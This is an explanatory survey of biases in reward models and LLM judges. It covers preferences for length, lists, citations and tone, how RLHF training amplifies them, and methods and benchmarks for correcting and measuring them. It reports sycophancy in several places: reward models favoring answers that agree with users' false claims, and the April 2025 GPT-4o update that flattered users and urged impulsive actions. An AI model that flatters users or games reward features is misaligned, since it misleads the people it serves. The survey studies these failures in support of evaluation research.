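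They also correlated the amount of each feature with the verdicts. A correlation of +1 would mean that the answer with more of the feature always wins. The average was +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so people on average had a weak preference for answers with less of these features.

To see whether the training data could be responsible, they audited 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When exactly one of the two answers was a list, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. When exactly one contained jargon, it was labelled the better one 54.4% of the time, even though people disliked jargon when it was the only difference. The jargon presumably came along with something they did like. The audit calls these labels human, but the collection combines several sources, including OffsetBias, a dataset made for training evaluators, so the 65.5% can't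 be attributed to annotators alone.

All four reward models were trained on this collection, so there is no comparison group trained on other data. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the data directly. When they removed every pair containing a list from their training data, the resulting reward model preferred the list version of an answer 51.0% of the time, close to an even split. They then added pairs in which a list wins. The preference rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.70%. A few examples were enough because no others contradicted them. Bharadwaj and colleagues had some success reducing bias with further training on pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses, which lowered average miscalibration to 32.5%.

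### From a bonus to a habit

How much does a preference of 65.5% matter once a policy trains on it? Suppose quality is otherwise equal whenever one answer is a list and the other is not. The Bradley–Terry model then gives lists a bonus of

ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64.

From the exact solution for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, the odds of writing a list change by the factor

exp(0.64 / β).

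At β = 0.1 this is exp(6.4), or about 600. At β = 0.5 it is 3.6. A model that started with lists in 20% of its answers would end up with them in 99% under the weaker penalty and 47% under the stronger one.

The bonus can also outweigh a difference in quality. If a plain answer deserves half a point more than the list, the list still scores 0.14 higher. At β = 0.1, a policy that was equally likely to write either answer at the start becomes about four times as likely to write the list.

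These numbers rest on strong assumptions. The reward model has to fit the 65.5% exactly and give lists the same bonus on every prompt. Training has to reach the best policy, which it rarely does in practice. The answers with lists also must not have been better in other ways, or part of the 0.64 is a reward for quality rather than for the list itself.

The preference for lists may also be real. People in the counterfactual test chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did, and a list is often easier to read. But training exaggerates even a real preference. If 34.5% of the choices went to prose because prose suited those questions, a policy that writes lists 99% of the time uses the wrong format for about a third of the questions. A reward model that gives every list the same bonus loses the information in the labels about which questions suit prose.

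Shapira and colleagues work out the general case. Sort the starting model's answers to a prompt into those with the feature and those without, and let p be the share that have it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among the answers with the feature and m₀ the average among the rest. Then the share changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all answers. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false claim, p is near zero and there is little to amplify. The averages of exp(r/β) also depend heavily on the few highest rewards, above all when β is small. A feature can therefore have the lower average reward and still spread, if a handful of the answers that have it score extremely well.

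Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor sycophantic answers to factual questions in which the user states a wrong answer or disputes a correct one. For each prompt, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then drew samples from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more samples made the kept answer more likely to agree with the user on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and less likely to agree on the rest.

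Training runs show the same drift on a smaller scale. Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to label a Llama model's answers, then trained the Llama model on the labeled answers with DPO. Lists and bold text became more common in every run, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither. The increase was larger when the Llama model kept writing new answers for the reward model to label, because the new answers could contain even more of what earned reward.

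A stronger KL penalty limits how much responses lengthen during training. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty on WebGPT, average length after training fell from 230 to 120 tokens, close to the starting model's 100. But the resulting policy won only 45% of comparisons with the one trained under the ordinary penalty.

### Annotators under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, ask whether annotators' mental state also biases their preferences. They hypothesize that people who label for long periods under stress, or who read distressing material all day, come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort.

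Working conditions in related jobs are well documented. Content moderators and safety labellers have reported repeated exposure to violent material, high daily quotas, insecure contracts and little psychological support. Strain could affect preference labels if the same workers move between moderation and preference ranking for one contractor, or if the ranking tasks themselves include conversations about abuse or suicide. Neither has been shown to change preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis and say that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited.

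The effect, if it exists, would matter because a small shift in the labels can produce a much larger shift in the model's answers. If a share f of the labels come from people in such a state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the probability across the dataset rises by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, an even choice becomes 53% to 47%, and the fitted reward favors the comforting answer by ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. At β = 0.1, that multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by about 3.3.

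As with any bias, collecting more labels doesn't reduce the shift. Annotators who share working conditions may also make the same errors, which makes the shift harder to measure without changing its size. If labels within groups of 200 annotators have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Neither agreement between annotators nor a test on held-out labels from the same workforce will reveal the shift.

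The hypothesis makes two testable predictions. Annotators' preference for unconditional comfort should grow with the time they have spent on distressing content. In trained models, the preference should appear much more on prompts about grief or loneliness than on neutral questions, whereas a general fondness for warm answers would raise warmth on all prompts. Testing the first prediction requires records that only the companies and their contractors hold. Outsiders can test the second, but a positive result would have other explanations, including a developer's decision to make the model more comforting. The case for the hypothesis would be weaker if labels were stable over time after accounting for topic, model version and instructions.

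A judge model that has learned the same bias could pass it on through AI feedback to a model whose developers never hired human annotators.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A shift of this general kind reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

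OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on May 2. According to this account, training combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights given to these signals shape the result. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

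Changing the weights can turn a penalty on flattery into a reward, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal subtracts 0.3 points from a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.5. Weighted 80 to 20, the two signals together lower the answer's reward by 0.14 points, but weighted 60 to 40, they raise it by 0.02. At β = 0.1, this shift makes flattering answers about five times as likely, relative to others, as under the old weights.

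OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published the real weights or a separate test of each change. Still, the thumbs data fit the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues, because the person who presses the button also wrote the prompt.

The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of prompts looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. These tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they measured something close to what the model had just been trained on. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision, and has since promised to test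 for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

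## Removing length and style from the reward score, from 2024

Reward models usually learn from their labels to favour long answers, and collecting better labels is slow and expensive. From early 2024, researchers tried correcting the score or the training objective instead of the labels. They began with length, which is easy to measure.

### A regression for AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by comparing their answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and baseline, and a chatbot's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The benchmark's designers randomized the order of the answers but did not correct for the judge's preference for longer ones, because people had shown a similar preference in the data they analysed. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer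 could easily exploit this. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. The first step fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m beats b) = σ(θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ).

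θₘ and θ_b are the general quality of the evaluated model and the baseline. ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length influences the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length has less effect. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The second step sets ΔL to zero and averages the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

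A developer could try to cheat by truncating a model's weak answers, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a mild penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model first.

With the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when its answers were concise to 51.6% when they were detailed. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ratings rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The regression requires data on which model wrote each answer and for which instruction, so it suits a leaderboard better than a training reward.

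### A length term inside DPO

DPO has no separate reward score to correct, but it also lengthens answers. In Anthropic's dialogue data, chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary DPO amplified this small difference, producing answers about twice as long as those in the data.

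They subtracted a cost α for every token from the reward that the policy maximizes. If |y| is the length of answer y, the best policy becomes

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x).

Solving for r gives the usual DPO expression plus α|y|. Putting that into the Bradley–Terry model gives the new loss:

−log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] + α(|chosen| − |rejected|)).

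Despite its plus sign, the length term discourages length. When the chosen answer is longer, the term already accounts for part of the label, so the policy learns less from that pair. With α = 0.01, a difference of 100 tokens is worth one point. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. The new loss gives a pair a weight of 0.27 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

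Park and colleagues trained a small model on dialogue and another on summaries, and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the chosen ones in the data. The length term made answers substantially shorter. Win rates rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Unlike the KL penalty, the term targets only length, and its advantage was clearer at equal length. Combined with a weak KL penalty, it kept answers as short as a strong KL penalty alone did, with win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries.

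*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO calculates the likelihood of an answer, so that length influences the training updates less. It reports better results, with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

### One output for length and one for quality

*ODIN* (2024) separates length from quality while the reward model is still learning. The reward model has two outputs, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, which share the same underlying network. Their sum has to predict the preference labels in the usual way. Training also lowers

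|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L),

where L is the answer's length and ρ is a correlation. This pushes the quality output towards no correlation with length and the length output towards a high one. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on r_Q alone.

The length output lets the model learn the preference for longer answers in the labels separately from quality. Without it, the model would either not learn that preference or include it in the quality score. However, the method requires training a new reward model, and many developers use one that someone else trained.

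### Subtracting length from a finished reward model

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct an existing reward model without any retraining or new labels. They assume that its score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(|x|).

The simplest estimate of b is the average reward of answers of similar length. Suppose answers of about 100 words average 1.0 and answers of about 300 words average 1.8. Answer A has 100 words and scores 1.5, while answer B has 300 words and scores 1.9, so B wins by 0.4. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, so A now wins by 0.4.

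The full method replaces these averages with a smooth curve, using a standard technique called LOWESS. For each answer, it takes a fixed share of the dataset closest in length, gives the nearest answers the most weight, and fits a straight line to their rewards. The line's value at that answer's length is the estimated bias. The method then repeats the fit several times, with less weight on answers whose rewards lie far from the line, and subtracts the final estimate from the reward. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

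The estimate is right only if longer and shorter answers in the dataset are equally good on average. Otherwise the curve reflects some real differences in quality, and the method subtracts those too.

Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench. The regression raised the average score by 2.93 points, compared with 2.18 for a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character and 3.11 for the two together. No model lost more than about one point with the regression. But choosing the shorter answer is right on 60% of RewardBench pairs, and on 90% in its hardest chat category, so the benchmark favours methods that lower the scores of long answers. Multiplying the subtracted amount by a constant γ confirmed this, because the best value on RewardBench was 1.4, which removes more than the whole estimated effect.

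A fixed penalty is also hard to set, because reward models use different scales. Eurus-RM-7B's rewards ran into the hundreds, and the penalty had no noticeable effect on them. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM already had almost no length bias (a correlation of −0.04 between length and reward), and the penalty created a bias towards short answers (−0.30). The regression left the correlation at −0.04. Such overcorrection matters more now that some judges already penalize padding.

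Huang and colleagues then used corrected scores to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and trained models on these pairs with DPO. For Llama 3 8B with the FsfairX reward model, the correction raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 41.8% to 51.4% and shortened the average answer from 2,404 characters to 1,867. The average score on eight other benchmarks fell from 62.7 before DPO to 61.9 with the correction and 60.5 without it.

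The same regression can remove the effect of headings, lists and bold text. Doing so raised the average RewardBench score by 1.86 points. Correcting for format and length together raised it by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone, possibly because the two features overlap.

### Favoured models and disagreeing judges

A reward model can also overrate everything that a particular language model writes, without anyone knowing which features are responsible. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, found that reward models sometimes scored Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model tuned on preferences, above models that people rated much higher in Chatbot Arena. They used the Arena's Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, to work out how often the overrated model O should beat a reference model R:

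P(O wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400)).

A model rated 50 points below the reference should win about 43% of the time. Suppose the reward model makes it win 80% of the time instead. CHARM looks for a constant to add to all of that model's scores so that its average win probability comes down to 43%. If the gap in reward were the same on every prompt, the constant would be

ln(0.43/0.57) − ln(0.80/0.20) = −1.67.

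The adjusted scores determine which answer wins each pair, and the reward model trains further on these new labels. Across five reward models, this raised the average score on RM-Bench by 0.74 points. Further training on uncorrected scores raised it by about 0.1 points. The reward model that was least biased at the start lost 0.3 points.

RM-Bench also shows whether the preference for style weakened, because it compares correct and incorrect answers written in different styles. In its Easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard pairs the incorrect one does. CHARM raised accuracy on Easy pairs for all five reward models but lowered it on Hard pairs for three of them. This may be because the Arena ratings reflect visitors' taste for lists and bold text.

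Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, also adjust Elo ratings, but without any human votes. In their setup, ten judges compare answers from ten models, and each judge produces its own ratings. The usual rule updates model i's rating after each comparison:

Rᵢ ← Rᵢ + K(result − expected result),

with K fixed at 32. UDA, short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, uses a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to replace the win or loss with a value between 0 and 1. The network sees how similar the two answers are to each other and to the answer that the judge itself would give, which can reveal self-preference. Its training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges' ordinary ratings.

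On 100 new prompts with human labels, UDA reduced the standard deviation between judges' ratings from 194 points to 71. It also raised the judges' average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. A plain average of the ten judges' ratings had a higher correlation, 0.89, so anyone who can run all ten judges has little reason to use UDA.

Agreement between judges can also increase while accuracy falls. When the researchers removed the inputs about the judge's own answer, the standard deviation fell further, to 66, but the correlation with human judgments dropped to 0.51, below the original 0.65. They acknowledge that if most judges prefer long answers, UDA may reinforce that preference.

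### Editing the reward model itself

Two methods from 2026 change the reward model's internal calculations. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, which targets five features: length, number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks, and words repeated from the prompt. Using 500 RewardBench examples, CIRM finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature, positively or negatively. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM sets those neurons to their median values, so they no longer respond to the answer. CIRM changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with two billion parameters, and 0.085% of those in FsfairX.

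Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM to both a fixed length penalty and the regression of Huang and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench in percent. In normal pairs, neither answer has a more elaborate style than the other.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | none | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
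| FsfairX | regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| GRM | none | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM | length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM | regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |

CIRM avoids large losses on Easy pairs mostly because it changes little. With FsfairX, it made results on the Hard pairs slightly worse. It changed little on RewardBench too. FsfairX was right on 95.1% of pairs with a longer correct answer and 77.9% with a shorter one, and CIRM moved each figure by about a tenth of a point. The regression lowered the first figure by 1.7 points and raised the second by 8.0, so its gain outweighed its loss on that benchmark.

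CIRM did better when its scores were used to choose the training pairs for DPO. With FsfairX and Google's Gemma 2 9B, the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate rose from 58.6% to 60.5%, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 55.3% to 57.8%. But answer length stayed almost the same, so these gains did not come from removing length bias.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit only the last step of the reward model. That step multiplies the model's internal representation of an answer, a list of numbers h, by a list of weights w and adds a constant. BiasReducer first trains a separate network to recognize seven attributes in h: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It learns them from natural differences between answers and, for all but hedging, from rewrites that add or remove the attribute. For each attribute, it then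 finds the direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases, and reduces the weights along that direction:

w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C.

At λ = 1, the score no longer has a linear relation to the measured attribute on the data used to find C. For each attribute, the method picks the λ that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than two points. On a new dataset, it uses the answers, without labels, to find which attributes most affect the scores, then applies up to four edits.

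Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on pairs from the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, came on Arena-StyleConflict. Liu and colleagues built this set from 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which the visitor preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would score 100% on it. All three tests concentrate on cases where style misleads, so they can't show losses where the more elaborate answer is better. The two-point limit is the main protection against such losses.

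The results from training policies are more reassuring. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on the original and the edited reward, and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade answers to 100 new prompts. With the edited reward, the share of unnecessarily wordy answers fell from 74% to 58%, and quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. For a small Llama model, quality stayed level (4.02 and 4.01) while the share of sycophantic answers fell from 11% to 3%. The researchers instructed the grader not to reward length or formatting in themselves, so it would not have penalized the shorter answers merely for being short.

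### Is a preference for length a bias?

A longer answer can contain more useful information, and a list can make it easier to follow. Critics argue that subtracting the effects of length and style from the score removes this value along with the bias. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the length penalty and the regression lower the scores of long answers more than necessary. Defenders reply that these methods remove only the part of the score that content doesn't explain. Dubois and colleagues, for example, describe their correction as separating the direct effect of an answer's quality from an indirect effect through length.

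The defenders' reply is too strong, because the regression on reward scores removes everything that length predicts, regardless of content. In the earlier example, answers of 300 words scored 0.8 points more on average than answers of 100 words. If 0.5 of that came from fuller answers, only 0.3 was undeserved, and answer B should still have won by 0.1. Setting γ to 0.375 would give this result, but we can't tell from the scores that 0.375 is the right value. *ODIN* has the same problem, since it trains the quality output towards zero correlation with length whether or not longer answers are better.

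Still, subtracting the effect of length doesn't necessarily erase the benefit of a more detailed answer. When Dubois and colleagues asked Mixtral, an open model, for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, its win rates after the AlpacaEval correction were nearly the same (23.0%, 23.7% and 23.2%). Claude 2.1's corrected win rate rose with detail, from 18.2% to 25.3% and 30.3%. Claude's longer answers may have contained more useful content, though the correction may also have missed part of the length effect.

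The RM-Bench results are a better test of how much to subtract, because the benchmark varies style separately from correctness. A reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. The regression comes close to this with GRM, and overall accuracy rises slightly. With FsfairX it subtracts too much, turning a strong preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones. This overcorrection explains the fall from 88.4% to 59.6% on Easy pairs, so the fall doesn't show that style was a sign of quality.

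One possible cause is that the regression fits a single curve to answers from all prompts. If some prompts get both longer answers and higher rewards, the curve will be too steep for comparing two answers to the same prompt.

The same overcorrection appears in training data. When Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to choose the best and worst answers for DPO, the chosen answer was the longer one in 63% of pairs before the regression and 42% after. The regression raised Gemma's length-controlled win rate from 55.3% to 60.6%, but lowered its ordinary win rate from 58.6% to 51.3% and its MT-Bench score from 8.07 to 7.96. These measures can't settle the dispute, because the ordinary win rate comes from a judge that favours length, while the length-controlled one removes the effect of length by design.

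In counterfactual tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models favoured longer answers much more than people did, but favoured lists about as much as people did. Removing the preference for lists completely would therefore move the reward score away from human judgment. The tests tried to keep the content the same, so they don't show what score a longer answer should get when it contains more information.

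That amount also depends on the request. Huang and colleagues note that their assumption can fail when every prompt asks for answers of a particular length, and they offer γ to adjust the correction. Choosing γ well requires human labels on similar prompts, including pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where it is worse. On a set where the longer answer is always worse, such as Arena-StyleConflict, a larger correction would nearly always look like an improvement.

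## Testing judges for many biases at once, from 2024

Developers can correct a score for length only after they discover that length affects the judge. Most early studies tested only one or two such cues, so it was unclear how many others mattered, or whether a judge unaffected by one would be unaffected by the rest. Benchmarks that tested judges on many cues began to answer these questions, and the results have changed considerably as the judges have changed.

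### The first lists

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper that tested for several biases, six in all. Sixteen models compared pairs of answers, including their own, to 50 questions and saw each pair in both orders. Four of the biases were order, length, self-preference, and "compassion fade", which here means that verdicts change when real model names replace neutral labels. To test for the other two, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt, either a false claim that "85% believe that System Star is better" or an irrelevant statement that System Star likes to eat oranges and apples.

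A judge choosing at random would have picked the endorsed answer in both orders about 25% of the time. Ten of the 16 models picked it more than 70% of the time, including ChatGPT at 86%. Human annotators sided with the claimed majority 47% of the time. Alpaca, a small open model, chose the answer named in the remark about fruit in 81% of cases, and ChatGPT did so in 6%.

GPT-4's score of zero on the claimed majority probably doesn't mean that it ignored the sentence saying most people preferred one answer. A judge that ignored the sentence would still have picked the endorsed answer whenever it was better. The zero suggests that GPT-4 either favored the other answer because of the claim or gave no usable verdict. The benchmark doesn't show which happened, because it doesn't compare each verdict with one on the same pair without the sentence.

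In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with a benchmark called CALM. It covers twelve biases, including most of those tested by Koo and colleagues. It adds, among others, authority bias, tested with an invented citation, and sentiment bias, tested by having a language model rewrite an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Another test makes the reasoning in an answer faulty but keeps its conclusion. The main measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change.

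None of the six judges was robust to every bias. When answers were rewritten in an emotional tone, between 65% and 80% of verdicts stayed the same. Claude 3.5 was the most robust judge to fake citations, with 87% of its verdicts unchanged, but the least robust to claims that most people preferred one answer, with 61% unchanged. Judges often gave a fake citation as a reason for their choice. But when the prompt showed that an answer was a revised version, they tended to score it higher without mentioning the revision, so reading a judge's explanation is not enough to find its biases.

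Ye and colleagues also sent unchanged prompts twice. GPT-4 Turbo kept 85.6% of its verdicts when nothing was added and 84.6% when a citation was, so nearly all of the apparent authority bias could be chance. Two years later, Lukassen and colleagues examined the released data and found that most of the citations belonged to other questions.

### Text-writing judges and reward models on one benchmark

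Both lists covered only judges that write out a verdict, but JudgeBiasBench, by Zhou and colleagues, also tests reward models. It groups twelve biases by whether the cue appears in the style of an answer, the surrounding prompt, the order of the answers, or a statement of the writer's gender or race. One less familiar bias is "superficial reflection", where the words "wait, wait, wait… let me think about it" between the answers make the later one look like a correction.

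The pairs come from HelpSteer3, a dataset with human labels. For the stylistic biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers to remove the feature from the better one and add it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers kept only pairs on which it still agreed with the human label. The score is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong when the cue is present.

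Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 10.2% of its correct verdicts turning wrong, while GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 35.2%. Models fine-tuned as judges did worse than strong general-purpose ones, losing between 23.9% and 42.4%. Two recent reward models from the Skywork series came close to the best text-writing judges, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to more and cleaner training data. Three of the biases don't apply to reward models, which score each answer alone. On the nine that do, a simple average of the losses is about 9% for Claude and 12% for each of the two Skywork models. The other five reward models lost between 20.6% and 26.6% overall.

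Formatting still overturned 12.2% of correct verdicts by Kimi K2, the most robust judge on that test, and half of those by some reward models. Claims of majority support still overturned 19.5% of correct verdicts by Claude, but only 8.8% of those by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

Adding a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the start of the better answer made reward models reverse 15% to 35% of their correct verdicts when the sentence stated a gender and 18% to 55% when it stated a race. But any personal statement is an odd way for an assistant to open an answer, and the benchmark has no neutral statement as a control. Lukassen and colleagues did include a neutral control, a note that the assistant identifies as a software engineer, and found that notes naming groups that face discrimination changed no more verdicts than it did. They didn't test reward models, and their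 notes stood outside the answers, so the reward models may still be biased. But the odd opening could account for an unknown share of the reversals.

The design also can't detect a bias against a stylistic cue, because the cue always appears in the worse answer. A judge that marks answers down for citing sources would get a perfect score on the authority test. Claude's 3.1% on that test could mean that it ignores citations or that it penalizes them.

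### Subtracting chance and moving the cue

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of the CALM tests with changes that address both problems. They tested two judges from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and five from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). They also gave the same prompts to eight typed decision models, a new kind of model that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Most of these are ordinary language models with further training, and at the median they cost 37 times less per judgment than the 2026 judges.

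Each model received 13,251 prompts with a cue and, twice over, the 972 originals. The measure is the excess:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change when the same prompt is sent again.

Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts when asked again, and a cue on its own would change 20. Random variation would also change about 2 of those 20 back and flip about 8 of the other 80. The researchers would see 26 changes and report an excess of 16. The measure can therefore understate a cue's effect, but it doesn't overstate it. The researchers report a bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess lies above 5 points.

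They added citations and padding sometimes to the better answer and sometimes to the worse one. A judge that favors a cue makes mistakes when the cue is on the worse answer, while a judge that penalizes it makes mistakes when the cue is on the better one. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the better answer in 59% of the pairs used for the citation test. It did so 94% of the time when the worse answer had an invented citation, and 27% of the time when the better answer had one. A benchmark with citations only on worse answers would have shown a large gain in accuracy, although the judge was mostly reacting to the citation.

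The table gives the excess in verdicts per 100, with the lowest and highest value in each group.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 | Eight decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
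| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| Citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| Citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |

Claimed majorities, famous names and the order of the answers barely affect judge models from 2026. In one reply to a claimed majority of 90%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy".

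The bias toward padded answers has reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored them, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 72% when the worse answer was padded. The 2026 judges are biased against padding. Their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded, and hardly changed when the worse one was. The bias toward citations has also reversed, with GPT-3.5 Turbo still favoring answers that have them and every later judge in the study biased against them.

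Emotional tone has the largest effect. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the median 2026 judge's accuracy dropped from 97% to 30%. Cheerful rewrites lowered accuracy less than sad, angry or fearful ones.

The decision models share these reactions and also have some of the older biases. Perplexity Decider and Clef are both built on Qwen3.8-27B, but a claimed majority changed 26 and 27 of their verdicts per 100 beyond chance, compared with 6 for Qwen itself. Something in the conversion to a decision model, or in the way it is queried, apparently brought the bias back, but the results don't show what.

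### A cue that changes no verdict

Because decision models return probabilities, their outputs also show effects too small to change a verdict. For the median model, adding citations, a claimed majority or an emotional tone, or swapping the answers, shifted the probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts. The verdict changed about as often. Repeating the same prompt shifted the probability by only 0.003 on average.

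Whether such a shift does harm depends on what the developer records. Suppose a cue lowers the probability a judge gives the better answer from 0.95 to 0.85. An all-or-nothing label records only which answer the judge preferred, so the cue changes neither the label nor the reward model trained on it. With soft labels, which record the probability itself, the cue reduces the difference in reward that the model is trained to assign. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference falls from 2.9 to 1.7.

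The harm is more direct if the policy trains on the probability itself. A feature that adds 0.10 to the score raises the reward by that amount every time, even on answers that would have won anyway. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of including the feature by exp(0.10/0.1), or 2.7. A test that counts only changed verdicts would miss this bias. The judges that write text may have similar shifts that don't show in their written verdicts.

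A judge's uncertainty partly predicts whether a cue will change its verdict. For most cues, 30% of the verdicts that a decision model gave with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were tone and citations on the better answer, which changed about half and 14% of the verdicts above 0.9, respectively. Better-calibrated models were not less biased.

### Do the rewrites change more than the cue?

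Critics of such tests object that a rewritten answer differs in more than the intended feature, so a changed verdict may be correct.

The objection applies to cues that change the answers themselves, such as padding, citations and tone, but not to cues that leave both answers unchanged, such as their order, a claimed majority or a model's name. Padding, citations and tone are the cues that still sway the 2026 judges, so the objection applies to nearly all the judgment bias that remains in these tests.

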